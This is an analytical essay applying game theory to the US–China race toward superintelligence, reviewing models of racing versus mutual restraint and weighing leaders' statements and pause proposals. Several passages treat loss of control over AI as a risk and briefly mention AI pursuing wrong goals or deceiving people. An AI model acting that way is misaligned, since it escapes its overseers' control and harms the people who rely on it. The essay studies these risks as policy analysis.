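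The break-even chance of losing control depends on how bad that loss would be compared with how good winning would be. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the break-even chance is 1 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent. The essay partly answers Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%." On these payoffs, that is true only for a government that thinks losing control would be less bad than winning would be good. A government could hold that view. One reader of the essay objected that a decision-maker might expect superintelligence to end aging, which could make W enormous for that person.

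Ash also worried about what would happen if the other side won. A worse defeat raises the amount of trust needed, but it does not move the break-even, because neither R nor T includes defeat. When q is 20 percent, increasing the loss from defeat from 10 to 90 raises the confidence a government needs in its rival from 44 to 80 percent. A milder defeat can produce deadlock, in which both governments prefer an open race to a pause. If the loss is only 2, this happens whenever q is below about 4 percent.

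### Slowing down without stopping

Other models compare a fast race with a careful one, so their results are weaker evidence on whether a government would give up winning. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, presents one such model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Coming first is worth G more than coming second. If either country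 accelerates, both lose c, which covers risks such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Accelerating against a careful rival changes a country's payoff by

T − R = (½ − x)G − c.

If the speed advantage is larger than the loss both countries suffer when either accelerates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Suppose coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating an accelerating one, compared with an even chance when both make the same choice. The speed advantage is then worth 2. If the shared loss is 1, each country does best by accelerating whatever the other does. If the shared loss is 3, each prefers mutual care, and will choose care if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too.

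A country that ranks R first in this model is still pursuing AGI and would welcome coming first, which it has an even chance of doing under mutual care. The model also rules out deadlock, because mutual acceleration is always worse than mutual care by exactly c. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c, which would mean that acceleration benefited everyone, and call this implausible. But a government that thought the warnings were exaggerated and the growth was real might believe c is negative, and Oye advises analysts to check for deadlock first.

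Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, so the countries can punish cheating. Suppose that each will accelerate permanently if the other does, and leave aside what they earn from AI before AGI arrives. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, a country that cheats gains 1 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and otherwise loses 1 because both countries then accelerate for good. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival responds. A deal could hold for years, even though the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once, and then fail as AGI came close. Faster detection of cheating would let it hold for longer. Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation is easier if careful development earns more before AGI than accelerating does.

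*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses temporarily to make its work as safe as possible. In the model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that pauses and wins never does. The 15 percent is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model values a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, so a harm of 5 is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

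Consider two equally capable states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent. Their formulas then give these results:

| Harm from a catastrophe, relative to a safe win | What the two states do |
|---|---|
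| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the threshold by about as much, because a brief speedup then has less effect on who wins.

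When one state leads, the model's result seems encouraging for a deal with the United States, if the United States is ahead. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice prefers to pause whenever its rival does, however small the harm. If the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion."

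In this model, the leader is willing to pause because it would probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds risk. One side still wins safely after a mutual pause, and the leader's R exceeds its T only because R includes a very good chance of being that side. If Washington accepted a pause that left its lead intact, this model would explain the decision without assuming that Washington was willing to share the outcome with Beijing.

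### Counting the risk of war

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the winner of an AI race could suffer from war and the concentration of power at home, as well as from losing control of its AI. They criticize the argument that the United States should rush to build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are rational, informed about superintelligence and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that, if they hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

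A rival that understood the stakes would have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it was finished, perhaps through cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories. This danger would disappear if the rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. Keeping the project secret would also help, but Katzke and Futerman think it is too large to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be very close, with no time left for safety.

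The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A system could give one country a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Methods of control would have to keep working on a system that was changing faster than anyone could study it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a concentration of power.

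They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table here swaps the paper's two unequal payoff pairs to match its text. Katzke and Futerman write that a country should build if its rival does. With the row player's payoff read first, the printed pairs would give 2 to a country that held back while its rival built, and holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

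With these payoffs, a country needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. This fits the paper's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the paper's own example requires much more confidence. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that is less risky. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too.

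Both cases are stag hunts, but they require very different amounts of trust because they assign different values to S, the payoff from holding back while the other state builds. That outcome is only slightly worse than an open race in the table, but as bad as losing control in the example. The example seems closer to Katzke and Futerman's starting assumptions, since a state concerned above all with survival would regard being at a rival's mercy as a disaster. If so, inspections would have to be much better than the table implies.

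The example also gives the United States no prize for winning, so any chance of losing control is enough to put R above T. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." A government that wanted this superiority for its own sake would gain a prize from winning as well as protection. By the earlier break-even calculation, at a 10 percent chance of losing control, it would prefer mutual restraint only if the harm were more than nine times as large as the prize.

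*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also considers conflict between the United States and China but begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the fastest economic growth, but in the equilibrium of the one-shot game each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of the technology becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

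Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack should discourage a government from starting to build. Root treats sabotage as a way for a government to improve its own position. The possibility of conflict can therefore support restraint in one model and undermine it in another. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help sustain cooperation, while Root finds that it makes competition worse, so the effect of repetition depends a good deal on what the modeller lets each side do between rounds.

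Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage would keep both sides from building superintelligence. Under a proposal called MAIM, countries would expect rivals to derail any such project, so none would go ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that if better surveillance made covert sabotage impossible and projects became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

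It is also uncertain how much the risk of war should lower T. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They think war becomes more likely if one side's AI is plainly improving itself very fast. If they are right, a government might take the risk of war seriously only near the end of the race.

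### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the stag-hunt models, because fear of a catastrophe does not slow the race, however severe the catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, two countries are already racing, and each decides whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it, costs 5 to deploy, and has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country would lose 900. The first country to deploy expects 90 − 90 − 5, or −5. The other faces the same catastrophe without any chance of the prize, so it expects −90, which is 85 worse than going first.

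If the harm from the catastrophe is 2,000 instead, going first is worth −115 and coming second is worth −200, so the difference is still 85. Because the harm falls equally on both countries, it cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a country deploys even though it expects a loss from doing so, and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive.

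In these examples, both countries would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. Tan's players do not have this option, because each assumes that the other will deploy. The model therefore compares P with S and leaves open how R compares with T. The harm from catastrophe also cancels out of P − S in the stag-hunt models, leaving (1 − q)W in the calculation for loss of control and (½ − x)G in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Tan accepts that the models start from different points, since Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race begins. The models suggest that fear of catastrophe can make a government want a deal but cannot make it hold back once it is sure that its rival will not.

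Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Tan describes a "saviour premium," the extra value a government places on going first when it believes its rival's AI would be less safe than its own. If a government in the earlier calculation sees a 20 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 40 percent chance that its rival would lose control, it still prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. But the confidence it needs in its rival rises from 44 to 62 percent. Even sincere warnings about reckless foreign laboratories can therefore push a government toward racing.

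Tan expects verification to calm the race early on, when each side can see that the other is far from AGI, but to destabilize it near the end, when a government that can see it is about to lose may rush to deploy an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would ease this problem. It also reduces G in the model by Abraham and colleagues, and lowers the harm needed to make a pause worthwhile in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Tan also considers requiring whoever deploys first to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it had no safety certificate. Removing the problem entirely would take a deposit of twice what the catastrophe would cost each country, which Tan concedes nobody could pay.

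Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. This may be true for a government that is sure its rival will continue. But a disaster could also raise a government's estimate of q from 5 to 20 percent, which in the earlier calculation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Neither side would stop alone, but both would now have reason to want an agreement.

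### What governments should prefer and what they do prefer

A model can show how a government would rank the outcomes if it held certain beliefs, but not whether Washington or Beijing holds them. Katzke and Futerman say that they assume, rather than argue, that states are rational and informed about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that states are informed, since policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that dismissed it would put q near zero and would want to win whatever ordinary advantages AI offers. If it also expected to gain more from an open race than from a pause, it would be in deadlock, and the argument about loss of control would not apply to it.

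A government that takes the danger seriously could still rank T first, because the break-even risk depends on how it weighs the harm of losing control against the benefit of winning. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk is 10 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* supports its case mainly with the views of technology executives, none of whom can commit a government to a treaty. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero.

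The two governments may also assess the risks and rewards differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both assess them the same way, and list this as a limitation of their model. In the calculation for loss of control, suppose that Washington puts the chance at 5 percent and Beijing puts it at 20 percent. Washington then has the prisoner's dilemma ranking and Beijing has the stag-hunt ranking. Both race, so convincing only one government of the danger would not be enough to prevent a race.

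It also matters whose payoffs count. Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power as a harm to the United States, but officials who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. Their argument is about American democracy, and it is not obvious how it applies to China, where one party already holds power. Chinese leaders might still fear a system that gave a rival faction or a company the means to displace them. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a ruling party facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of what would be rational for the country.

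Roussel and colleagues answer the general objection in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. They say their model is meant to refute the common claim that a moratorium must go against a state's self-interest, not to predict a pause, and that whether the conditions for one now hold is "a separate question." They concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. This is a fair defense of the model, but it does not show what either government actually prefers.

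They also argue that governments are moving toward the point where a pause would make sense, because experts and the public are more concerned about losing control and several countries have set up AI safety institutes. This is some evidence that officials have heard of the danger, but it is weak evidence about R and T, as are the testing facilities on CSET's list of signals.

Katzke and Futerman defend their assumptions differently. They take them from the people who want a crash program, so anyone who rejects the assumptions also gives up the reason for the program. This defense works well against someone who says that superintelligence will decide the balance of power and that the United States must therefore get it first. It works less well against the position they describe as dominant in American politics in 2024, that the United States should keep a general technological lead over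 China, because a government can want that lead without having any view on superintelligence.

Something similar may be true of China. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy. That priority would explain a lack of urgency in China, but its leaders might still accept a decisive lead.

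The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs would matter. If an official warns that a rival's AI would be dangerous, that is a reason to fear the rival winning alone (S), which can justify racing as much as negotiating. A warning helps to rank mutual restraint (R) above winning alone (T) only if it covers the government's own AI systems.

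## What leaders say about winning and about restraint

Officials in both countries say they want to lead in AI. We can infer little from this about how they would rank mutual restraint, because a government in any of the four games prefers winning alone to being beaten (T > S). A statement is relevant to a deal only if it compares mutual restraint with an open race (R against P) or with winning while the rival holds back (R against T).

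### Washington on winning and on rules

The Trump administration set out its aims in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. The plan describes a race for global dominance and compares it to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power. It calls for faster innovation, more data centers and power supply, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on the chips that rivals can buy. It also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI systems. Like Nicholson's 1903 railway memo, it does not consider what would happen if neither side built.

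Vice President J. D. Vance came closer to a comparison at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he told the assembled governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning in the same speech that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." Regulation that kills an industry would do so even if every country adopted it, so Vance's warning, taken literally, implies that strict common rules would be worse than an open race (P > R), which is the deadlock ranking. But "excessive" leaves room for milder rules, and Vance was arguing mostly with European regulators, not turning down an offer from Beijing. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, which is a reason to fear a rival's victory (S) but doesn't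 show how he would rank a truce.

On November 19, 2026, Trump spoke in Shenzhen to leaders of the 21 economies in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool notes, reports that he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI." SI is short for "super intelligence," Trump's name for all AI, so the remark was not specifically about systems that far exceed people. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency, adds that Trump took pride in the United States being the "world leader" in AI and said the technology had to be watched.

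Sources differ on one word in the quotation. IANS has "robust," but Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and Anadolu's Turkish version also has "globalist." If Trump opposes robust regulation, he would presumably oppose a strict treaty with Beijing, but if he opposes globalist regulation, he might object only to rules made by international bodies and could still bargain with Xi Jinping directly.

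Trump's next statement on the subject fits "globalist" better. Back in Washington on November 20, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is the best evidence in Trump's own words that he prefers some joint rules to none (R > P). But the evidence is weak, because Trump named no activity that either side would limit. He was also presenting the trip as one of the most successful presidential visits in American history, which gave him a reason to play up whatever Xi had said.

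The Chinese account of the meeting is more modest. China's official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It mentions AI only as an area where Xi said the two countries should coordinate.

### Beijing on leading and on control

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main statement of its AI ambitions in July 2017. The goal was for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall by 2030 and for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Translators have rendered this phrase both as "the world's primary AI innovation center" and as "a major" one, because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean either "main" or "major." Only the first translation means that China aimed to rank above every other country. On either reading, the State Council was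 saying that it would rather lead than trail, as the American drafters did eight years later.

In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so leaders. According to the published summary, he conceded that China was still weak in basic theory and key technologies, and called for self-reliance (自立自强) and work oriented toward applications (应用导向). He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks and proposed better laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which a government can put in place at home without slowing its AI development.

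That July, three days after the American plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan addressed to other countries. Its 13 points covered shared infrastructure, data, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, with a central role for the United Nations. The proposal of common safety rules is weak evidence that China prefers them to unrestrained competition (R > P). But the plan included no limit on how capable AI systems could become, so a country could follow all of it and still try to build the most powerful model in the world.

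Xi's warnings became more specific in July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English version of his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi's call covers his own country's AI, unlike Vance's warning, so it bears on T as well as S.

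The English version blurs the logic of that sentence. The Chinese text, Xi's *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), uses a construction (越是 … 越要) that means "the more … the more." Xi was saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control. He did not suggest that the technology should wait for those safeguards. Elsewhere in the speech he compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said that China wanted it to run both fast and steadily.

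It is also unclear what Xi wants humans to control, and which humans. Arcesati notes that "controllable" (可控) has long been a stock word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower and probably means AI systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished risks that arise inside the technology (内生) from those that derive from it (衍生), which may point to worries about how models are built. But an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech took a broader view of human control, which included preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati doubts the speech shows that Chinese leaders are worried about the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers abroad.

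Xi raised AI with Trump twice that autumn. At the White House on September 24, he said that the two countries competed in AI but could cooperate even more, according to the Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026). He said that each should play to its strengths and that they should not put up defenses against each other (相互设防). He proposed more dialogue on risks and benefits, and joint work against misuse. According to the same readout, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

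In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The Chinese readout, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), uses 安全风险 for "safety risks," and 安全 means both "safety" and "security." American officials thinking of runaway models and Chinese officials thinking of cyberattacks or foreign chips could both agree to that wording. The phrase about human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) also appears word for word in the Shanghai speech, so it is standard wording and its repetition adds almost no evidence.

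Yang and Wang also include a remark by Trump that the English readout omits. Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能, the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence. The word is almost certainly a literal translation of Trump's name for AI, and its place in a list with farm products and energy suggests he was thinking of trade. But a Chinese reader could take the remark as an American offer to work together on machines far smarter than people.

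### How the statements sort

| Statement | What it implies | Comparison it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Leading is better than trailing | Neither |
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Strict rules do more harm than good | R against P, leaning to P > R |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | China needs its own technology and domestic safeguards | Neither |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning is better than losing | Neither |
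| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Common rules are better than none | R against P, leaning to R > P |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI could escape control, and no country should develop it alone | R against P, leaning to R > P; touches on T |
| Xi to Trump, September and November 2026 | Coordination on AI's risks is better than none | R against P, leaning to R > P |
| Trump at APEC, November 19, 2026 | AI has dangers, but rules that stifle it are worse | R against P, leaning to P > R |
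| Trump in Washington, November 20, 2026 | Joint safety rules are better than none | R against P, leaning to R > P |

No official of either country says in these statements that joint restraint would be better than winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" does not show how he ranks winning against a truce, because it compares winning only with losing.

The closest statement to a comparison of R with T is Xi's remark in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country." The remark rejects a unilateral lead, but the Chinese phrase, 某个国家的独奏, is closer to "a certain country's solo," which suggests the United States. A government that trails has good reason to object to its rival's lead, and that objection concerns its own S. Xi's alternative was a "symphony of international cooperation." He was comparing American dominance with shared development,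 neither of which is mutual restraint.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions at Shenzhen as contrasting approaches. They differ on how much regulation there should be, but their rankings of outcomes are closer than they sound, because a government that prefers winning alone to mutual restraint (T > R) could have made either speech. If it also preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race (R > P), it would willingly coordinate against accidents and misuse while trying to win.

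Even Chinese writers who dislike talk of a race tend not to ask anyone to give up trying to win. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University and not an official, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the word "race" rewards speed over safety and leads each side to treat the other's precautions as hostile. In a crisis, a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Xiao proposes separating the governance of risks from competition over capabilities, and writes that this "does not require abandoning competition." Xiao considers sweeping agreements unrealistic and prefers exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises for AI accidents, and a way for the two governments to contact each other when one happens. These steps could prevent a disaster, but by Kydd's reasoning they are too small to reveal much about preferences.

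The missing statement probably counts very little against a preference for restraint. An American president who called a truce better than victory would give political opponents a slogan, and saying the same would weaken a Chinese leader's position in any negotiation. If 10 percent of stag-hunt governments would say it anyway, and 2 percent of the others (invented figures again), silence would lower the estimated chance that a government prefers restraint from 30 percent to about 28.

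### Is Beijing racing toward superintelligence?

Americans who think that the United States must win usually assume that China is trying to win the same race. Abiri quotes OpenAI warning the American government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." OpenAI was not neutral, since it was commenting on policies that would govern its own business, and Abiri's thesis is that AI companies use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. China's State Council did set a goal of leading in AI by 2030, but it did so before large language models existed, and a country can lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence.

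There is better evidence for a race. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, although it can also mean "general-purpose AI." Some Chinese executives have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chinese leaders seem happy to show off what such companies build. Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated.

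Nearly everything Chinese leaders have said about what AI is for, however, concerns its practical uses. The government's flagship program, the AI Plus Initiative, aims to put AI to use across the economy, and in August 2025 the State Council called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030. In Shanghai, Xi boasted about smart devices in homes, intelligent manufacturing, and industries worth over a trillion yuan. He offered poorer countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system. Arcesati sees in the speech high hopes for "physical AI," such as robots, as a source of growth. The emphasis on self-reliance is consistent with this focus on practical uses, since a country that depends on AI in every factory will not want a foreign government to be able to cut off its chips. But it would be equally consistent with a race to superintelligence.

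The strongest argument that Beijing is not racing for superintelligence may be its support for open-source models. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power would be foolish to let its companies publish their best work for rivals to copy, yet Xi was still encouraging open source in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, gives a more competitive reason for the policy, which is that free Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology, especially while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. She adds that rising training costs and rising dangers may push companies to close their models anyway. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, but cannot tell whether the motive would be fear of dangerous models or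 fear of leaking know-how. Fear of dangerous models would be some evidence that Beijing takes the risks seriously, while fear of leaks would be some evidence that it values a lead.

Judging by what leaders have said so far, Beijing seems to be pursuing AI adoption and self-reliance more than superintelligence. The evidence that it is racing to superintelligence comes mostly from Chinese companies and American competitors. But the two aims are compatible, and a government that began by putting AI in factories could decide to join such a race once superintelligence looked close.

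Even if Beijing cares mostly about adoption, it may not prefer mutual restraint to winning. Such a government would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so the promise, like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, would be weak evidence of its attitude to restraint in general. It would give up much more by limiting the AI that runs its factories, and might well prefer an open race to any truce over that AI. Its preference could be different again for frontier models, which serve both the pursuit of superintelligence and industrial use.

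### The audience problem

Governments tailor their statements to their audience, and what they stand to gain depends on whether they are ahead. A trailing state benefits from praising restraint, even if it would race once it got ahead. The leader might slow down, other trailing countries will approve, and export controls start to look unreasonable. A leading state benefits from praising victory because this encourages investors and persuades allies to buy its technology. It might talk this way even if it would accept a truce. China's calls for control and the United States' calls for victory are therefore what one would expect from their positions in the race.

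Suppose that 85 percent of trailing governments with the stag-hunt ranking would praise restraint, as would 80 percent of those without it. If a trailing government praises restraint, the estimated probability that it has the ranking would rise only from 30 percent to 31 percent. Among leading governments, the figures might be 30 percent and 10 percent, and the same praise would raise the estimate from 30 percent to 56 percent.

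Xi's speeches contain signs of this. In Shanghai, right after asking countries to keep AI under human control, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American limits on chip sales. The September line about not putting up defenses against each other also fits those limits. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks that in Shanghai Xi was courting the many countries without frontier AI companies, and that policymakers in Washington were not his intended audience. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, drew a similar conclusion from Xi's speech to executives at APEC. He told Kurtenbach and Castillo (2026), in *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, that China "wants to be seen as a partner" while Washington restricts access.

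In Shenzhen, both leaders changed their emphasis depending on their audience. On November 18, Xi presented large AI models to executives as an achievement of the region and a source of growth (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next morning, he told the other APEC leaders that AI was an engine of growth and urged its "broad application" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*, 2026). He raised human control with Trump that afternoon. Trump opposed regulation in front of the APEC leaders, but a day later he told reporters about new joint rules. Neither man was necessarily lying, but a scholar who read only one of these speeches would get a misleading idea of the speaker's views.

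Abiri argues that American politicians and companies use the race with China to make safety rules look unpatriotic, and that this rhetoric persists because it benefits both groups, whether or not it makes the country safer. If so, some American statements about beating China are meant to influence domestic regulation. Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that brief would be worth much less than the speeches imply, so T would be lower for any official who recognized this.

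Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, says that when Chinese models lagged, Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern, and leaders tended to leave safety to the end of their speeches. Xi gave it a prominent place only once Chinese models were approaching the frontier. If China praised safety only because it was behind, it should have done so most when it was furthest behind, so the audience problem does not fully explain what Chinese leaders say about safety.

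Lu's explanation is partly that China has a new audience. A country that wants to sell AI to the world and help write its rules has to show that it shares the world's worries, such as those of the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for binding limits in 2025. But Chinese leaders may also have grown more worried as the dangers became more immediate for China. An earlier warning from Xi favors this second explanation. Arcesati notes that he had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. The party publishes summaries of these sessions, so the warning was not confidential, but his first listeners were the officials who would have to act on it, not foreign customers.

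The 2017 plan also fits the simple account poorly, because China was behind when it announced that it would lead. The plan's audience was largely domestic, including the local officials and companies whose money and effort it was meant to attract. Trump's claim about joint rules is the opposite case, because he spoke well of cooperation while the United States was ahead. By the calculation above, his claim should count for more than the same words from Xi, though Trump was also addressing an audience, as a president reporting on a successful trip.

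## How Washington and Beijing answered calls to pause

A government that refuses to pause while its rival continues prefers an open race to being beaten (P > S), as it would in any of the four games except chicken. If it refuses even when its rival would pause too, under inspections it trusts, it prefers the race to a truce (P > R). What a refusal reveals therefore depends on whether the proposal was conditional on China's restraint.

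| Proposal | What it asked for | Who was to act | Did it depend on China's restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories would not | Not by name, though the pause was to cover all the key developers |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Unstated | No |
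| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower gains in capability, with outside checks | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then governments | Only for slowing by more than the American lead |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Developers under American law | An American law could not bind Chinese laboratories |
| Amodei's post, December 2026 | A verifiable pause | All countries | Yes |

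### The early proposals and Vance's answer

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, including Elon Musk, wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly on their own. No government imposed one. A month after the letter, China's Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence.

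Some people who now want to slow down think the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently or deceive people effectively, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a pause would have delayed the danger without reducing it. A government could have ignored the letter in 2023 and still have wanted mutual restraint once researchers could learn something from a pause.

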